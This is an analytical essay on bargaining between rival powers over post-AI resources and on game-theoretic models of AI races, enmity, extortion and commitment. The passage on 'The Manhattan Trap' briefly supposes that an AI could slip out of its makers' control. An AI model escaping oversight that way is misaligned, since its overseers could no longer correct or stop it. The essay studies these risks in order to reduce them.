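The parties could grow in step, each keeping its agreed share of power and retaliating if the other gets ahead. This resembles a tactic Schelling recommends for building trust. Suppose two people have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first gives the other a chance to cheat, but if they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Growing in step works only if each side can see what the other is building, both care enough about the future, and no single step is decisive. The last condition may fail in space, where self-replicating machines could turn a small hidden lead into a large one.

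The parties could also make a short-term agreement and renegotiate it in stages. A first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be. But new terms will reflect any change in power since the last deal, so the weaker side loses much of its insurance. The parties may also race to be in the strongest position when the deal runs out.

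States might instead bind themselves in advance. Each could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, with instructions to respond to any breach, even when a response no longer helped. Or each could install systems that would damage its own resources if it broke the deal. In Forethought's model, a state with a 99 per cent chance of winning would break an even split unless such a system would destroy at least 45 per cent of its resources, whether it won or lost. Each side would also have to confirm that the other's system worked as described. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to build superintelligent AI defeats its own purpose, expresses doubt that any realistic commitment can bind states that believe their survival is at stake.

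Finally, the parties could build a joint enforcer, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that both helped design. An enforcer strong enough to stop a great power would be extremely valuable to capture. Forethought hopes that AI systems could be made tamper-proof and easy to check, though nobody has yet shown how. Forethought also suggests that rivals could merge some functions, as members of the European Union did with trade and currency, until neither could easily manage alone.

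Most of these methods depend on detecting a breach before it is too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on agreements that rely on special computer hardware, suggests that verification may reduce what a state gains by defecting first. It adds that building rules into the hardware might be more stable if even a brief breach could give one side a decisive advantage. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

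It also suggests making the deal smaller. Suppose the winner gives the loser 10 per cent. If the odds are even, each side ends up with either 9,000 units or about 1,000, which on the logarithmic scale is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units. That is 30 times what the race is worth without a deal, and more than half of what an even split would give. The winner would also have much less reason to cheat, since a penalty of 10 per cent of its resources would be enough to deter it, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. Even a promise of 1 per cent would make the race worth about 1,000 units to each side.

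### Deciding too early, and rivalry after a split

Deals that depend on uncertainty have to come early, when people may understand little about what they are trading away. Forethought compares this with the reasons societies don't let children take on debt or sign long contracts. Someone might sell a claim to distant galaxies because they can't imagine wanting them, and later discover many uses for them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

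Forethought suggests safeguards such as tests of whether people understand a deal, rules for cancelling deals that were unwise from the start, and a limit on how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps 10 per cent. These safeguards could also block good deals. Allowing cancellation is especially dangerous between great powers, because the side that pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that the original terms were a mistake.

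Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the essay, suggested several alternatives. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser successors to work out the terms. He expects truly wise deals to look very different from any in the essay. Agreeing only on principles would reduce the danger of deciding too early, but the parties would need to trust whoever interpreted them.

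Another reader worried that even after a successful split, two powers spreading through space could fight, threaten each other or use up resources in a race. Forethought likes having two powers share the future because people could compare the two systems and the two sides could trade. The reader would prefer the United States and China to build one AI system together, with some influence for each side, and let it manage all the resources. This would make compromise and enforcement easier, but a mistake in the system's design would affect everything. A third reader thought that if the two countries could cooperate this well, they should first agree not to build superintelligent AI until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

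### Threats and extortion

The knowledge that helps two parties find a good bargain can also help one extort the other. To trade well, A needs to know what B values and what B hates. If A already planned to do something B hates, A could offer not to do it in return for something else, and both would benefit. But A could also threaten to do something purely because B hates it.

Suppose each party holds 50 units, and A can spend 1 unit on something that B considers as bad as losing 40. A gains nothing from the act itself. If A can bind itself to go ahead unless B hands over 30 units, B does better to hand them over, since it keeps 20 units instead of ending up with the equivalent of 10. A gains 30 units if the threat works and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the threat is worth making even if the chance of success is only 1 in 30. A party could therefore gain from making such threats even if it had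 to carry out most of them.

Schelling shows that combining two negotiations can make extortion possible where neither would have allowed it alone. Suppose that in one negotiation B has a clear best choice and A cannot change it, while in the other both want the same result. If they negotiate both at once, A can threaten to spoil the result they both want unless B gives way on the other issue. But combining issues is also one of the best ways to find a compromise, so parties that refuse to do it may miss good deals.

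With perfect foresight, nobody would carry out such a threat. Either B would give in, or A would know that B would refuse and would not make the threat. In practice, A may misjudge B, or both may bind themselves to incompatible positions before either learns what the other has done. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that parties might rush to commit first, which could lead to conflict. The binding commitments that would make a sharing agreement reliable could therefore also make threats more dangerous.

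In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could outweigh all the gains from trade. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, or are cheaper to produce. Suppose a unit spent on an executed threat does *k* times as much harm as a unit normally does good. If a fraction *e* of all resources goes to executed threats, the total value is

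(1 − *e*) − *ke*

If *k* is 1, spending 1 per cent of resources in this way lowers the total by 2 per cent. If *k* is 100, the same 1 per cent cancels all the value of the rest. If trade would raise the value of the future from 50 to 90 per cent of the best possible, threats that used just 0.4 per cent or so of resources would cancel that gain with *k* at 100.

Views with a ceiling on value can be just as vulnerable. Suppose good and bad are scored separately, each by the formula *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the number of units of resources spent on it. If 990,000 units go to good uses and 10,000 to executed threats, the good scores 0.999999 and the bad scores 0.9999. They almost cancel, although the good uses get 99 times the resources. But if the ceiling applies only to the balance of good over bad, and a unit of each counts equally, the same threats make almost no difference.

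These examples show what is possible, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how much of the future's resources would go to executed threats, and they say they haven't studied the problem in depth. They note that little public writing exists on it, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. Successful extortion would do harm even if nobody carried out a threat, because resources could pass from scrupulous parties to unscrupulous ones.

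A legal system could ban threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all parties would accept a reliable one, or whether it would last. A party can also protect itself by committing in advance never to give in. Schelling stresses that it must do this before the other side commits, because refusing to give in after that only ensures that both suffer.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines a less confrontational defence, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. A party lets an AI agent bargain on its behalf and gives the agent an extra goal that the party doesn't care about. In the example above, B's agent would object to some harmless event as strongly as to the one B hates. A could then threaten to cause the harmless event instead and expect the same response. If the bargaining failed and A carried out its threat, A would still lose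 1 unit, but B would keep the full value of its 50.

A loses nothing from this arrangement, so it has no reason to resist it, whereas it might resist if B refused to give in to any threat. But the arrangement does not stop extortion, because the agent will still give in whenever B would have. It also works only if A believes that the agent has the extra goal. Even then, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. B could give A a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat. But if A made that threat anyway, the agent would be more likely to refuse, and B could suffer the harm it was trying to avoid.

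## How the degree of conflict changes predictions about races

Rivals who can't agree on how to divide the resources, or don't trust the agreement they have, may race to take everything. How much danger they accept depends on how bad each thinks losing would be. Game theorists have studied this closely for races to build powerful AI. Those races matter for cosmic resources because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

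### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first such AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

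A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams with *e* above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The larger μ is, the more a team's skill matters compared with how much safety it gives up. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by giving up half its safety. If μ is 10, giving up all its safety closes only a tenth of the gap.

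Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it was going to win with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

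*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but not its rivals', chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. Suppose the leader's safety is *s* and enmity is *e*. The follower gets (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it does so. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI works 30 per cent of the time if enmity is 1 and 60 per cent of the time if enmity is 0.5.

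The table shows the risk of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The formulas apply when μ is small enough that every team takes some risk, and the last two columns are for two teams with μ = 1.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 67% | 56% |
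| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 67% | 42% |

When capabilities are public and μ is greater than *e*, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe. The last formula then needs an extra term, (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*). With this term included, the formula gives the 42 per cent figure.

Halving enmity removes the danger when neither team knows its own strength or its rival's, because neither then takes risks. Some danger remains when they know more, because a team that knows it is weak will still take risks, and so will two teams that know they are almost equally strong.

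The more teams there are, the lower enmity must be to remove the danger. With no information and μ = 1, two teams are fully safe when enmity is at most 0.5, but five teams only when it is at most 0.2. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk among five teams from 80 to 60 per cent.

### What sharing the prize does to enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, but they treat *e* as given and don't derive it from what the teams stand to win. The derivation is simple if we know how each party values resources. The calculations below are not in their paper. If *W*, *L* and *D* are a party's payoffs from winning, losing and disaster, then rescaling them to fit the model gives

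*e* = (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*)

In the earlier example, the winner of a race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each party considers a disaster as bad as being left with 1 unit, then losing is as bad as disaster, so enmity is 1 no matter how the parties' value depends on their resources.

Now suppose the winner gives the loser 1 per cent, leaving the winner with 9,900 units and the loser with 100. If value is logarithmic (base 10), the payoffs from winning, losing and disaster are about 4, 2 and 0, and enmity falls to about 0.5. If value is linear, the payoffs are 9,900, 100 and 1, and enmity falls only to 0.99. The table gives the risk for two teams with μ = 1 under four assumptions about how value depends on resources.

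| Value of *x* units | Enmity if the loser gets 1% | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* | 0.99 | 49% | 66% | 66% |
| Square root: √*x* | 0.91 | 45% | 65% | 63% |
| Logarithmic: log *x* | 0.50 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Bounded: *x*/(*x* + 25) | 0.21 | 0% | 45% | 19% |

Promising the loser 1 per cent of the resources therefore changes a race between parties with logarithmic or bounded value, but hardly affects one between parties with linear value. Diminishing returns alone are not enough to make the promise effective, since under square-root value 1 per cent of the resources is worth only about a tenth as much as winning. The winner would have to give the loser a third of the resources to bring enmity between linear parties down to 0.5.

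These results also depend on how bad the parties consider a disaster. Treating it as equal to 1 unit means a party is indifferent between losing the race and everyone being ruined. If parties with logarithmic value instead consider a disaster as bad as being left with 0.01 units, its payoff is −2. Enmity is then 4/6, or 0.67, even if the winner shares nothing, and the risk with no information is 25 per cent instead of 50. If they consider it as bad as being left with 0.0001 units, enmity is 0.5 and that risk disappears without any sharing. A logarithm has no lowest value, so we can make enmity as low as we like by setting disaster equal to a small enough number of units.

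Parties with linear value are much less sensitive to this choice, because having nothing is only 1 unit worse than having 1 unit. Without sharing, their enmity would halve only if a disaster were about as bad as winning all 10,000 units is good. A party could see a disaster that way if, for example, it cares about the deaths as well as the lost resources.

The winner could also lower enmity without giving anything to the loser. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise to the same race: whichever company wins will donate a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. If donation enmity *g* is how bad such a donation is on the scale from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as disaster), the companies behave as if their enmity were

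*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*g*)

Suppose *e* is 1 and the winner will donate half its profits. Effective enmity falls to 0.5 if the companies value the donations as highly as their own profits, and to 0.625 if *g* is 0.4. It falls here because both companies value what the winner gives away.

A pledge can be worthwhile even if the companies don't care much about the causes. Suppose two companies with μ = 1 and enmity 1 know each other's capabilities. They avoid disaster only a third of the time and each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of one sixth. If both pledge to donate everything, neither has a reason to cut corners, and each gets the full value of the donations. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, both would gain from this pledge even if they valued the donations only a fifth as much as their own profits. This assumes that the winner would keep its promise.

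Lower enmity also reduces the resources rivals spend on competing. Spending in the two-party Tullock contest is proportional to the amount in dispute, and therefore to enmity. If each unit of spending always reduces the parties' payoffs by the same amount, halving enmity halves the waste. But the waste doesn't disappear at some threshold, as the risk of disaster can. Two parties with logarithmic value who have agreed to give the loser 1 per cent might race safely and still waste a good deal of effort.

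### How much a small lead matters

In the original model, by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model of two states in which luck also affects who wins. The logarithm of a state's odds of winning equals its lead in score times a number *m*, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 73 per cent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the original model.

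Enmity is dangerous only if cutting corners on safety helps a state win. In this model, giving up a small amount of safety ε raises a state's chance of winning by at most *m*ε/4, where *m* is decisiveness. If both states start fully safe and enmity is *e*, that better chance raises the state's expected payoff by at most *em*ε/4, while the added danger lowers it by ε/2. So if neither state knows how capable either of them is, both choose full safety whenever *em* is at most 2. At enmity 1 they stay fully safe up to a decisiveness of 2, and at enmity 0.5 up to 4, so reducing enmity can offset an increase in decisiveness.

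According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, losing a race can be terrible either because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology gives the winner so much power that even a mild rival would be dangerous. Two hostile states developing their next fighter jets have little reason to cut corners, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. Control of space resources is an extreme case of the second reason, unless the winner leaves the others a secure share.

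Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind may give up on winning and take fewer risks, but two states that learn they are close may both cut safety drastically. In the original model, the added risk from close rivals is the larger effect when skill matters a lot. For two teams with μ = 3 and enmity 1, the risk is about 15 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 30 per cent if capabilities are public. When luck matters more, the reduction in risk from states that give up can be the larger effect. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6.

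Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret and didn't set off a race. These cases show how the mechanisms could work, but the researchers don't use them to test the model, and each case has other plausible explanations.

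A race is also more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, as it would if both sides carried out risky tests during the race. Part of the benefit of each state's caution then goes to its rival. Suppose the two states contribute equally to overall safety, the state with the better score always wins, μ is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the risk at enmity 1 is 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when only the winner's safety counts. At enmity 0.5, it is 25 per cent instead of zero. A state that partly values its rival's success loses less by protecting it, but still too much to choose full safety.

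### Whether rivals can hold back

In all these models somebody finishes the race, but rivals could also agree not to run it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligent AI are better reasons for restraint. It grants race advocates' assumptions that the first state to build such an AI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about their survival. If so, a state that sees its rival about to succeed might attack the rival's data centres first. An AI that could overpower every army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and if it improved fast enough to give them such a lead, they would have little time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overthrow their own government.

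The paper models the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does best to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

But the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint depends on what states want. Suppose that mutual restraint would eventually lead to an even split of 10,000 units, while a state that raced alone would take them all unless it caused a disaster, which it values the same as having 1 unit. A state with logarithmic value would hold back if racing carried more than about an 8 per cent risk of disaster, the same limit as for breaking an even split. A state with linear value would hold back only if the risk were above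 50 per cent. States that care mainly about survival behave like those with logarithmic value, so the argument for restraint is strong on the paper's assumptions, but it is much weaker for parties that want as much of the universe as possible.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a less hopeful conclusion. In their model, two countries each choose whether to speed up by spending less on reducing risks. The country that comes second still benefits as the technology spreads. If the advantage of coming first outweighs the perceived downside of rushing, both countries tend to rush, even if both would be better off with a slower race. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downside is greater.

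Enmity can determine which kind of game the rivals are in. Suppose two parties each choose whether to rush or to be careful, and being careful carries no risk. If both choose the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90 per cent of the time. If the winner rushed, disaster follows with probability *d*. Comparing the expected payoffs gives the following results.

| Enmity | Rushing is always best | Best to do as the rival does | Care is always best |
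|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* below 44% | 44–80% | *d* above 80% |
| 0.5 | *d* below 22% | 22–67% | *d* above 67% |
| 0.1 | *d* below 4% | 4–29% | *d* above 29% |

At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, parties with enmity 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma and will both rush unless something binds them. At enmity 0.5 they are in a trust dilemma, so each will be careful if it is confident that the other will be. At enmity 0.1 neither rushes, whatever it thinks the other will do. Reducing enmity can therefore remove the need for enforcement even if the parties' interests still differ.

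A similar pattern appears when rivals can watch each other and change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop their AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is pacing, in which the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible.

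Firms in this model can pace without a contract, even though each firm's profits fall as its rival gets ahead. They don't need to value each other's success, as long as they fear the disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience and faster progress in safety research favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to maintain, because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a large lead before its rival can respond.

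### Races that nobody wants

Rivals may race even when all of them would prefer that nobody build the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, each firm can expect to gain from the technology's arrival if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level the firms keep racing even though they expect its arrival to make them worse off.

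An example shows why such a number exists. Suppose the technology is worth 100 units to the firm that develops it first, every firm loses 30 units in a disaster, and there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if anyone races. Each of *n* equal firms then expects 50/*n* − 15 units, which is a gain of about 1.7 units with three firms and a loss of 2.5 with four. But if one of the four drops out while the others continue, it expects to lose 15 units, because it still faces the risk of disaster and can no longer win the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

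*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect. If a party will suffer the disaster whether or not it takes part, the danger cancels out of its decision and gives it no reason to stay out. The effect is strongest when one party's choice barely changes the total risk. In the example, one of the four firms would do better to drop out only if doing so cut the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to below about 8 per cent.

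With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because each firm can use them to increase both safety and speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes help everyone, itself included, by convincingly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the prize from the effect of shared danger. In its model, three AI companies race for a prize, and each also has a stake that it keeps, win or lose, unless there is a disaster. In the main example, the prize is three times as large as each stake, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. This corresponds to an enmity of 0.75.

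The risk of disaster in this example is 75 per cent. It falls to 12 per cent if speed no longer affects who wins, and to 6 per cent if the companies follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. So some excess risk remains even without a contest, because each company ignores the harm its speed could do to the others. By Gan's formula, shrinking the prize to the size of one stake would lower enmity to 0.5 and the risk to 49 per cent.

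These figures are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to match an assumed speed of research. Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one company, because its rivals slow only part of the way to its new pace, and under some prize structures they speed up in response to a small slowdown.

### Assumed payoffs and believed ones

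The models represent the loser's payoff differently. Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Bova and their colleagues use a parameter called enmity for how bad a party considers a rival's success. Gan and Abraham and colleagues instead give the loser a benefit, such as a surviving business or access to the new technology. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that a rival's victory is no better than losing control of the AI. This fixes enmity at 1, so the paper's model can't show how a promise to share would change the race.

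Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity, which real rivals are unlikely to have. When capabilities are public, the reasoning behind their formula suggests that only the follower's enmity matters, because the leader cuts its safety only as far as it must to stop the follower from overtaking. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a follower with enmity 1 chooses a safety of 0.3, whatever its own enmity. A promise to share therefore helps most if it reassures the team that is behind.

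They acknowledge that having teams choose once and go straight to the equilibrium is a simplification. Fudenberg and Koh show that repeated choices can allow restraint that a single choice would not. But repetition doesn't always help. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related result from dynamic models, in which a wider gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

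A more basic problem is that nobody has measured enmity for any real competitor, and people's statements imply very different values. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That implies an enmity below 1 even towards Nazi Germany. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as calling Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI, which suggests an enmity close to or above 1.

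Parties act on the payoffs they believe in, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities have a true enmity of 0.5, but both believe that the loser will get nothing of value and so act as if it were 1. They will accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster when they could have had none. By their own values, this halves each team's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.375.

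Leaders often describe the race as winner-take-all. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". According to Transformer, the technology executive Alexandr Wang told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and many others in Silicon Valley have made the same case. Such statements aren't reliable evidence of the payoffs, since people who want public money or lighter regulation have a reason to exaggerate the stakes. RAND warns that governments may overreact to a lead that won't last, or fail to see when an early lead will become permanent.

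Leaders can also change their position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. This fits a model in which companies fear disaster and would slow down together, but it doesn't show how any of them would feel about losing the race.

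A party's statements about victory can raise its rivals' enmity. In 2024 Amodei urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. A state may privately intend to leave its rival a comfortable share, but that intention does not make the state safer if the rival expects to get nothing.
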